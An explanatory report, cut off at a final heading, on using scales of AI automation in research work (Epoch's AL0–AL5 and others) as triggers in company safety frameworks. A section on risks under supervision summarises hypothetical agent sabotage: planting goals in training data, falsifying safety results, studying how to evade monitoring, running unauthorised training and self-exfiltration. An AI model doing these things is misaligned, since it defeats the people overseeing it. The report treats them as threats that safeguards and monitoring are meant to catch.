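# Levels of AI automation in expert work as triggers in company safety frameworks

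## What capability thresholds are and where scales of automation come from

Frontier safety frameworks set out how AI companies will manage the most severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three are built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or carry out a further review. Some thresholds concern a single dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others concern AI that does the work of expert staff, especially AI researchers. A single threshold fits this work less easily because an AI system can do a tenth of a job, half of it, or all of it. Engineers have long had scales for grading partial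 automation, and a company could in principle tie its safeguards to the steps of such a scale.

### The if-then commitment

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if those mitigations are not ready.

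The primer gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" is that the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need this protection because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

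Developers cannot directly test whether a model has crossed a threshold such as enabling novices to build and release a weapon, because the test would mean letting them try. They use easier tests instead, such as sets of biology questions, and reason that a model that fails these cannot do the harder task. Passing does not show that the model can do it. Some companies therefore keep a buffer by introducing safeguards when tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its top threshold for cyberattack ability. Before reaching a final determination, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

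The three companies differ in how firmly they tie capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the document as its models approach or cross those thresholds. Anthropic matched its thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards, the AI Safety Levels, and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025. It loosened that link in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), having found preset levels harder to judge than it had expected. Google DeepMind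 calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its 2024 version left the safeguards for each level to be decided case by case. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes this as a difference from the other two companies.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's policy as giving veto points over large advances in capability to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to have an independent say in the company's governance. He adds that Anthropic can change the document at any time, so outsiders are mostly relying on trust. Since April 2026 the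 Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy versions (2026). California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks, but companies still have a good deal of room to decide where to set the thresholds.

### Four forerunner scales

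A scale of automation ranks working arrangements between a person and a machine by how much the machine does or decides. The oldest one still in regular use has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the wording that later writers usually reprint, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortened list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then reports to the human. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

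The lower steps on this scale differ in who thinks of the options, the middle steps in whose consent counts, and those near the top only in what the human is told. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes how Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model of types as well as levels of automation. In their model, a system can have a high level of automation for gathering information and a low level for acting on it.

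The best-known scale of automation is the one for cars. The engineering standards body SAE International sets it out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1, in the older wording reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that from Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3 it does so only under limited conditions and with a person ready to take over. According to EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, Level 4 needs no standby person within the conditions the system is designed for, and Level 5 removes the limits on those conditions.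 The step from Level 2 to Level 3 has caused the most dispute.

Two of SAE's rules matter to anyone adapting its levels for another field. First, a level depends on the roles the designers assigned, even if people don't follow them. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. Second, the level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels at different times. SAE attached no duties to its levels, so regulators had to supply them. Its summary sheet, *Automated driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* paper nonetheless treats them as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation in a field where mistakes can be fatal.

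*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) applied the idea to AI in general, using two scales instead of SAE's one. The performance scale compares a system with people. A "Competent" general system, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The autonomy scale describes who leads. At level 1, the human fully controls the task and hands mundane parts of it to the AI. At level 2, the AI plays a substantive part, but only when the human calls on it. At level 3, the human and AI work as equals and set goals together. At level 4, the AI leads and the human guides it or does sub-tasks. At level 5, the AI is fully autonomous.

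In this scheme, better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but nobody has to use them. A company might build a very strong system and still run it as a tool, and the paper explains why people will sometimes want no AI at all, such as for teaching, examinations or safety. The paper also suggests that tests for general AI could include items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which would have connected its scale to a company's safeguards from the start.

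*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a choice that the developer makes separately from capability. (An agent here is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or browsing the web.) To show this, the paper varies only the user's role, keeping the same agent, model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

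- As *operator* (level 1), the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches or completes lines of code.
- As *collaborator* (level 2), the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can edit its work or take it over at any point.
- A *consultant* (level 3) gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes. The user may no longer have any way to take control directly.
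- An *approver* (level 4) hears from the agent only when it hits something it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or an action that needs a signature.
- An *observer* (level 5) can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses these five levels to sort the agents that firms build for themselves into risk tiers, with tighter controls at higher levels. It is a proposal for tying duties to levels of autonomy, though it is meant for ordinary business software.

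The newer scales share terms but can use them differently, which makes them easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, lists two sets of levels that both include the word "consultant." Morris and colleagues use it for the AI when the human is firmly in charge, while Feng and colleagues use it for the human when the agent runs the work.

| Level | SAE International: driving | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user |
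|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No AI | (none) |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | High automation | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Full automation | Agent | Observer |

### Ability, permission, share of work and speed

Arguments about automation levels often run together four quantities that can move independently: what a model can do, what its developer allows it to do, how much of the work it does, and how much faster the work goes. One task is enough to pull them apart. Suppose a company is training a new model on several thousand chips, and partway through the run the error measure, which ought to fall steadily, jumps. Somebody has to find the fault and fix it. (The figures that follow are invented.)

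Researchers measure *ability* with tests. For example, they might give an agent the logs and code from twenty past failures and find that it diagnoses and repairs sixteen of them unaided.

*Permission* is what rules and software settings allow an agent to do. On the live run, the same agent may read logs and propose a patch, but only an engineer may restart the job. If the company dropped that rule, the agent would still score sixteen out of twenty on the old failures.

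*Share of work* depends on what happens over weeks of real failures. The agent might read nearly all the logs and write nearly all the patches, or it might do very little because the engineers distrust it or are used to doing the job themselves.

*Speed* is how much faster a task gets done with AI. A large gain on one task may speed up the whole project only slightly. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast, assuming that the steps follow one another. For example, if debugging takes a tenth of the project's time and AI cuts the time to fix a fault from ten hours to three, the project becomes about 1.08 times as fast. Even instant debugging would make it only 1.11 times as fast.

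The time a model saves can differ from the share of the work it does. An engineer may save a day by asking a model one good question, even though the model did little of the work. An agent may write every patch and save no time if checking a patch takes as long as writing one. Autonomy can also differ from capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent can consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run by itself on simple jobs.

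Even one of these words can be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of the RSP described a threshold at which AI would compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, or that AI capabilities as a whole would advance twice as fast. The two can differ greatly, as the debugging arithmetic suggests. About five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of capabilities.

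Most of the earlier scales grade what a system is permitted to do. SAE's levels depend on the role the system is designed for, Feng and colleagues' on how far the developer designs an agent to run without its user, and Sheridan and Verplank's mostly on whose consent the computer needs. Morris and colleagues use two scales, one for performance, which grades ability, and one for how people and AI work together. None of these scales measures how much of an organisation's work AI does, or how that affects the pace of the work. Epoch AI's newer scale for tasks in AI research, which runs from no automation (AL0) through assistance and delegated execution to full autonomy (AL5), comes closer to measuring AI's share of the work.

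If a company's safeguards depended only on what an AI is permitted to do without approval, the company could avoid them by adding an approval button. Feng and colleagues raise a related difficulty about existing thresholds. They observe that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used success at completing certain long tasks autonomously, such as AI research or earning money, as a mark of risk. An agent that earns money alone would then count as more dangerous than one that fails to do so alone, even though the risks are similar if the second agent succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve".

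To address this, they propose an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent with no help, then add help in stages (approvals, then advice, then shared work) until it reaches a set success rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. This is much more informative than a pass-or-fail result, but it does not isolate ability. An agent whose developer made it wait for approvals will stall in the round without help, however good the underlying model is. To use the evaluation for a safety threshold, testers would have to remove such restrictions first.

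### Why AI research became the test case

Companies have had to take these distinctions seriously in AI research and development (AI R&D). OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of three categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its AI R&D threshold into one about jobs and one about speed. The first is the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The second is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, a measure of how fast models gain from added resources and better methods.

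AI R&D also suits a graded scale. Concern grows with the amount of work that AI takes over, because each model helps produce the next, which may cross the weapons or cyber thresholds before the company has its safeguards ready. In the weapons example, the feared harm comes from one success, so the useful question is whether the model can do the task. Measurement is also easier in AI R&D, at least in principle. An AI company can watch its own engineers and has the code, the logs and the records of who did what, whereas nobody can watch novices build a pathogen with a model's help. However, the same company holds nearly all the evidence and decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

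By early 2026 the existing thresholds had become hard to apply. In February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the RSP's threshold for automated entry-level research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had revised its threshold for the automation of AI R&D. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then examined what the report said about automated R&D, using a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

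## The six automation levels and how they are measured

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, published the six automation levels in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. The levels are part of a project to improve forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Many experts care about that date because automated research could speed up AI progress enormously, which they call an intelligence explosion. Forecasters usually extend trends in things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can complete, but these trends don't show which parts of a researcher's job AI has taken over. The paper therefore lists the tasks that make up the job and rates each one from 0 to 5. Three months after publication, Anthropic used the scale to rate its own research work.

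### The rubric

Epoch gives examples of its levels in a companion document. The examples in this table are invented and apply all six levels to the faulty training run described earlier.

| Level | Epoch's criterion | Repairing the training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing. | An engineer reads the logs, finds the fault and writes the fix. |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text. It changes neither how the work gets done nor who does it. | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error code means. |
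| AL2, assists | AI clearly speeds up or improves parts of the task. A human mostly drives and reviews everything. | A model picks out suspicious lines in the logs and completes the engineer's code as she types. She checks all of it. |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction. A human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. | The engineer tells an agent to compare two saved copies of the model, then to test a suspect batch of data, then to write a patch. She chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. |
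| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. | The engineer asks an agent to find out what went wrong and fix it. The agent investigates, then writes and tests a patch. She approves the patch before the run restarts. |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. | An agent notices the jump at night, repairs the fault and restarts the run. The engineer reads about it in the morning. |

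AL1 and AL2 are degrees of assistance, AL3 and AL4 are delegated execution, and AL5 is full autonomy. The criterion for moving up differs from level to level. A task moves from AL1 to AL2 when AI brings a real gain in speed or quality, and reaches AL3 when AI does a large share of the work. The main change from AL3 to AL4 is that the engineer hands over the whole job instead of pieces of it. A task reaches AL5 when the human stops supervising and approving the work, even if the AI does exactly what it did at AL4.

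So the scale mixes speed, share of work and permission, which are three of the four quantities. A model that saves the engineer a day still rates only AL2 if she does most of the work herself. An agent that must wait for her approval rates AL4, and the same agent doing the same work rates AL5 if the company lifts that rule.

Ability, the fourth quantity, has no level of its own. AL0 covers both tasks that no model can do and tasks on which nobody has tried a model. With the same model, a task could be rated AL4 at a company that gives its agents access to the training cluster and AL2 at a company that does not. A rating therefore describes a task at one place and time, much as SAE's driving levels describe the feature in use rather than the car.

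### The list of tasks behind the ratings

The title of Epoch's post refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve. Economists use it to estimate, among other things, how many workers AI could affect. O\*NET's closest entry to a researcher at a frontier AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of its fifteen tasks is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost anything an AI engineer does, and Epoch wanted tasks narrow enough to rate.

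It arrived at more than sixty, in six categories that follow the research cycle. Each category has inputs and outputs. The fourth, "Run", might start with a finished benchmark and the software around it and end with a set of results. Epoch divides "Run" into three parts:

- monitoring training and evaluation runs, catching problems and restoring the run to health
- keeping large clusters of hardware working, well used and quick to recover
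- keeping the service that answers users' requests stable and fast

The repair job in the table above belongs to the first of these.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when AI would plausibly automate parts of it at very different times. Without this rule, a single entry might cover both watching a training run and deciding whether to abandon it. AI might do nearly all the watching and contribute almost nothing to the decision, so a middling score would be wrong for both. They divided the work most finely around tasks that call for "taste", such as judging whether a training method deserves a larger trial, because people disagree about those tasks in particular.

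They also considered organising the list by stage of model development (main training, further training and use). They dropped the idea because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear several times and others would fit nowhere.

Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective". The list of tasks came from a literature review and brainstorming, and each rating is the compilers' judgment of how far current AI automated the task. They hoped others would replace these judgments with firmer measures, such as internal benchmarks, surveys of researchers or a classification of companies' usage logs.

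Better ratings would still be hard to combine. A plain count of automated tasks gives writing a summary memo the same weight as choosing the next experiment, and AI systems may not need the memo if they can share results with one another in other ways. Automation may also create tasks that are not on the list. More fundamentally, Epoch acknowledges that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. If so, the list would leave out the most important work.

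### How Anthropic built its index

Three months before publishing an index, Anthropic explained in *When AI builds itself* why it thought outsiders needed one. Public benchmarks test what models can do, but Anthropic argued that only direct evidence from inside the companies can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly complains that the evidence depends almost fully on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

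On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released what it called a prototype of the R&D Automation Index. Epoch's researchers had rated AI in general from the outside, whereas Anthropic rated its own work from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Press accounts put the sample at about 15,000 tasks and describe a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level, which would make it roughly six times as detailed as Epoch's list. Claude models did the research for the index and assigned the ratings. The index is the share of the work at each automation level.

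Records have a clear advantage over experts' impressions because they concern particular pieces of work that somebody did, but they are still indirect. A message that reads "Claude fixed the data loader" doesn't show whether the engineer made one request or spent the afternoon steering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries a risk of error.

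The share of work that AI leads also depends on how the company counts work, such as by tasks or by hours. Suppose a hypothetical team completes ninety one-hour repairs and ten forty-hour design decisions. If AI leads every repair and none of the decisions, it leads 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the hours. Both figures are correct, so a company could choose whichever made it look more cautious or more impressive. Anyone comparing two companies' indexes would need to know that both counted work the same way.

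Some of the alternatives avoid ratings. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other things, the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the share that goes to things such as computing power rather than to people. A company could calculate this from its accounts, without needing a model or employee to judge who led a task. But the share would also rise if the company simply bought more chips.

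Kwon worked on both this paper and Epoch's list, which complement each other. Automation levels measure only the extent of automation, so a laboratory could have 26% of its work at AL4 with excellent oversight or with hardly any. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates.

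### What the index showed

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area of its R&D where Claude had reached AL5.

The 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3, which was still the most common level. There, AI did large pieces of the work while a person chose each step and joined the results together. Less than 10% remained at AL2 or below. By August, then, AI was doing more than assisting with most of the work of Anthropic's researchers, but people still directed it closely.

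At AL4 a person still sets the task, supervises it and approves the output, so the AL4 figure is not the share of research that Claude does alone. It also differs from the share of code that Claude writes, which Anthropic put at more than 80% of the code it merged in May. If an engineer dictates every step and Claude types the code, that code counts toward the share, but the task is only at AL3.

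The AL4 share could have risen from under 1% to 26% because tasks that people used to direct closely moved up to AL4, or because the mix of tasks changed. For example, a team might have 100 tasks, one of them at AL4. If agents make small repairs so easy that the staff request 34 more, all at AL4, the AL4 share rises to 35 out of 134, or 26%, without any of the original 100 tasks changing level. Better models probably account for a good deal of the actual rise, since Anthropic released several in those months. To tell which change it was seeing, a company would have to follow the same types of task over time, which a hierarchy of several hundred task types should make possible.

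Later evidence from Anthropic is consistent with people delegating heavily while staying in charge. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October study in which Anthropic compared the hours worked by its agents and its employees. The agents' total hours first exceeded the employees' in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees.

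The same study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as an instruction, a decision or an approval. The time people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew, from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is what one would expect at AL3 and AL4, where the attention of the person in charge is the scarce resource. It also suggests why a count of agents or agent-hours would be a poor substitute for the index. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, but that count doesn't show how many were waiting for a reply.

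METR gave an outside assessment in November, after working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people at Anthropic told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion, writing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's assessment supports the finding that nothing had reached AL5, but it does not verify the 26% figure, because METR did not re-rate the tasks in the index.

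Anthropic has promised to keep publishing the measurements, and the August figures appear to be the latest. In the same post, McCandlish promised a separate report on how fast AI was progressing inside the company, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of jobs. On 6 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic released its index, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

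The definition of the intern seems to combine elements of AL3 and AL4 on Epoch's scale. Completing a few days' work from one well-defined assignment sounds like AL4, but working "under human direction" sounds more like AL3, depending on how close the direction is. OpenAI's data don't settle which level applies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that ran for four to eight hours.

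OpenAI's definition of the intern milestone includes the length of the task, which Epoch's scale does not. A five-minute change to a configuration file and a three-day investigation can both rate AL4 if an agent completes most of each from a short request. The investigation requires much more trust, because the agent makes many more decisions before anyone looks at the result. Epoch's list accounts for this indirectly, by separating tasks that AI would automate at different times.

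However, two milestones give much less detail than six levels. An organisation could go from having its first dependable AI intern to handing over most of its research without reaching another milestone. The job titles also suggest a system that can do a person's whole job, but automation has so far been uneven. A system might match an experienced researcher at running experiments and do worse than a student at choosing them.

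### Who chooses the question and who checks the answer

*ZGCM-1* (2026), another developer group's technical report on an open model for mathematics and online search, shows that unevenness clearly. The developers rated how far AI carried out the different parts of the project, using their own scale, which grades autonomy but not productivity or output quality. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at L2 and never went above L3. The report concludes that developers should rate autonomy task by task rather than give the whole workflow a single level. A single figure for a laboratory, such as the 26% at AL4, can hide a similar split between operations and design.

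The top level of the *ZGCM-1* scale is stricter than the top level of Epoch's. In *ZGCM-1*, a system at L4 plans, executes and repeats its work independently within objectives that people have set. To reach L5, it must also identify the research objectives and coordinate work across the stages of R&D. Epoch's AL5 requires only that the AI do the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. If an engineer tells an agent to keep a training run healthy and it does so for a month without help, the agent is at AL5 by Epoch's wording but at L4 on the *ZGCM-1* scale.

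Anthropic seems to read AL5 somewhere between the two. In Mint's account, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. It would not have to set the direction of research. The finding that no work had reached AL5 therefore depends partly on which definition Anthropic's raters applied. Under the plain wording of Epoch's rubric, some routine job might already qualify.

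Other scales assign levels by who checks the result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems for automating scientific research, has five levels from L0 to L4. At L2, the AI carries out substantial parts of the research, sometimes over many steps, but people keep the authority to verify and accept the findings. The survey places several well-known systems at L2, including The AI Scientist, which produces whole research papers. That system would rank near the top of any scale based on the amount of work done, but it is rated L2 because a human still has to decide whether the paper is right. The survey presents its upper levels as targets and does not claim that many current systems meet them.

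Mathematics is the clearest case for separating the process from the result, because experts can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes grading AI-assisted results separately for autonomy and significance. The autonomy grades are primarily human work, collaboration between humans and AI, and essentially autonomous work. The significance grades range from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. For example, an AI might prove a minor lemma alone, while people might prove a major theorem with an AI supplying one decisive step. A single scale would have to rank one result above the other, but two grades show that the first is more autonomous and the second more important.

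Epoch's levels do not measure how important the work is. This could matter in AI research, where one good idea about training may be worth more than hundreds of routine repairs. A laboratory could report most of its work at AL4 even though people supplied all the important ideas, or report a small AL4 share that included its most valuable work.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, uses a single scale of autonomy. At the highest level, Level 4 ("AI as Research Associate"), the researcher provides an idea and a plan that covers goals, measures of success, approaches already tried and promising directions. The agent then works for hours or days, formalising the mathematics, running experiments, analysing the outcomes, and updating a written report and a to-do list. The guide warns that the agent may pursue an unproductive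 direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

This is the guide's highest level, and it closely resembles Epoch's AL4. *AutoResearch AI* uses level 4 for research that AI conducts autonomously. A rule that referred only to "level 4 automation" would therefore mean quite different things depending on which scale its drafters were using.

### What the levels were published for

Neither Epoch nor Anthropic published its scale as a trigger in a safety framework. Epoch wanted a better basis for tracking and forecasting automation, and it mentions frontier companies' model documentation as one place where a shared vocabulary would help. Anthropic presented its index as information for the public at a time when, in the company's words, the world was considering slowing the pace of AI development, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and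 development*. Anthropic attached no duty to any value of the index, so a doubling of the AL4 share would not by itself require the company to strengthen a safeguard.

The company has since adopted a different kind of rule for AI that builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, and in its full form they would do so without people.

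*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait fourteen days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. On this account, a new frontier model triggers the wait, so Anthropic doesn't first have to work out how much of its research AI is doing.

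## The case for triggers at intermediate levels

An intermediate trigger would attach duties to delegated execution (AL3 and AL4). A framework might, for example, require a company to keep central logs of its agents' actions once AI leads a quarter of its research. The main argument for such rules is that AI can damage a research programme while people still supervise it, and that safeguards against that damage may take longer to build than AI takes to move up a level.

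### Risks that begin under supervision

At AL4, an engineer decides whether to approve an agent's repair to a training run based on evidence the agent gave her. If the agent also made a hidden change to the training data, she may well approve that too.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms such sabotage could take. Agents might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in the artificial data that trains later models, falsify the results of safety experiments, or use computing power meant for ordinary experiments to study how to evade monitoring. These cases are hypothetical, but none requires AI that can replace the research staff. An agent would need only enough access and a supervisor who misses what it does.

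Supervisors could already miss a lot. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generated more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Much of the checking is now automatic. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A slower system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, but they do show that people at Anthropic depend on automated systems to choose which suspicious behaviour they look at, even though no work is at AL5 yet.

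### Slow safeguards and small duties

Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They expect that defending AI software against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. The two-year figure is a judgment, but if it is roughly right, a company that starts preparing when AI reaches full autonomy will start far too late. The company may also get little warning, as CSET cautions that extreme "intelligence explosion" scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

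Some safeguards also depend on people who still know the work. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on research could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and that companies might employ fewer researchers. A company that waited until AL5 to design its checks might have few people left who could design them well.

A trigger at an intermediate level can impose a small duty. Anthropic's first framework treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic must evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it need not apply them yet. A checkpoint at AL4 could work the same way.

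Light duties also let a company practice applying its own definitions. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated R&D in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It would be better to discover such problems while crossing a threshold only requires an extra evaluation. A trigger at an intermediate level would also address METR's criticism that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration that occurs before full automation.

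### Two thresholds and four safeguards

Clymer and colleagues drew up their proposal after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy. It sets two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have ready before reaching it.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Suppose a company produces 100 units of research a month. It would produce 45 without agents, and 60 with agents but half the staff. It would therefore lose 55 units by giving up the agents and 40 by laying off the staff, so it has crossed the threshold.

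Most of that company's work might be at AL3, because the test measures how much losing its agents would hurt the company, and that loss can be severe even when the agents work under close direction. The definition is also ambiguous, since laying off the least productive half of the staff would hurt the company much less than laying off a random half.

No company will run this experiment, so the proposal lists indicators to watch:

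- the volume of code that agents generate autonomously
- how far agents can do tasks that take human researchers a long time, such as weeks
- how helpful technical staff find the agents

Before Threshold One, a developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and how it establishes that they are safe. It should not let AI assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. It should also have tools that detect agents misusing computing power on a large scale, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, and a plan for restricting or shutting down those agents. The tools and the plan must withstand agents that try to get round them, unless the developer has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

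Threshold Two concerns rapid improvement towards catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. AI agents cross it if they could bring themselves or other systems to that point:

- quickly, for example within a year
- with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training
- with no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills

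By then, a developer should be rapidly disclosing to its home government any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Its security should stop well-resourced attackers from stealing its critical software and stop AI systems from copying themselves off its servers. All the indicators for Threshold One still apply. Developers might also measure the pace of algorithmic progress, run controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and track scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The proposal names no metric for Threshold Two because its authors doubt that anyone can specify the right evidence in advance. They add that AI may never cross that threshold.

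Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the proposal does not bind companies. A company could still adopt the thresholds as deadlines. The proposal comes closest to a graded scale where it advises developers to strengthen control and security step by step as internal automation grows.

### A pause at double speed

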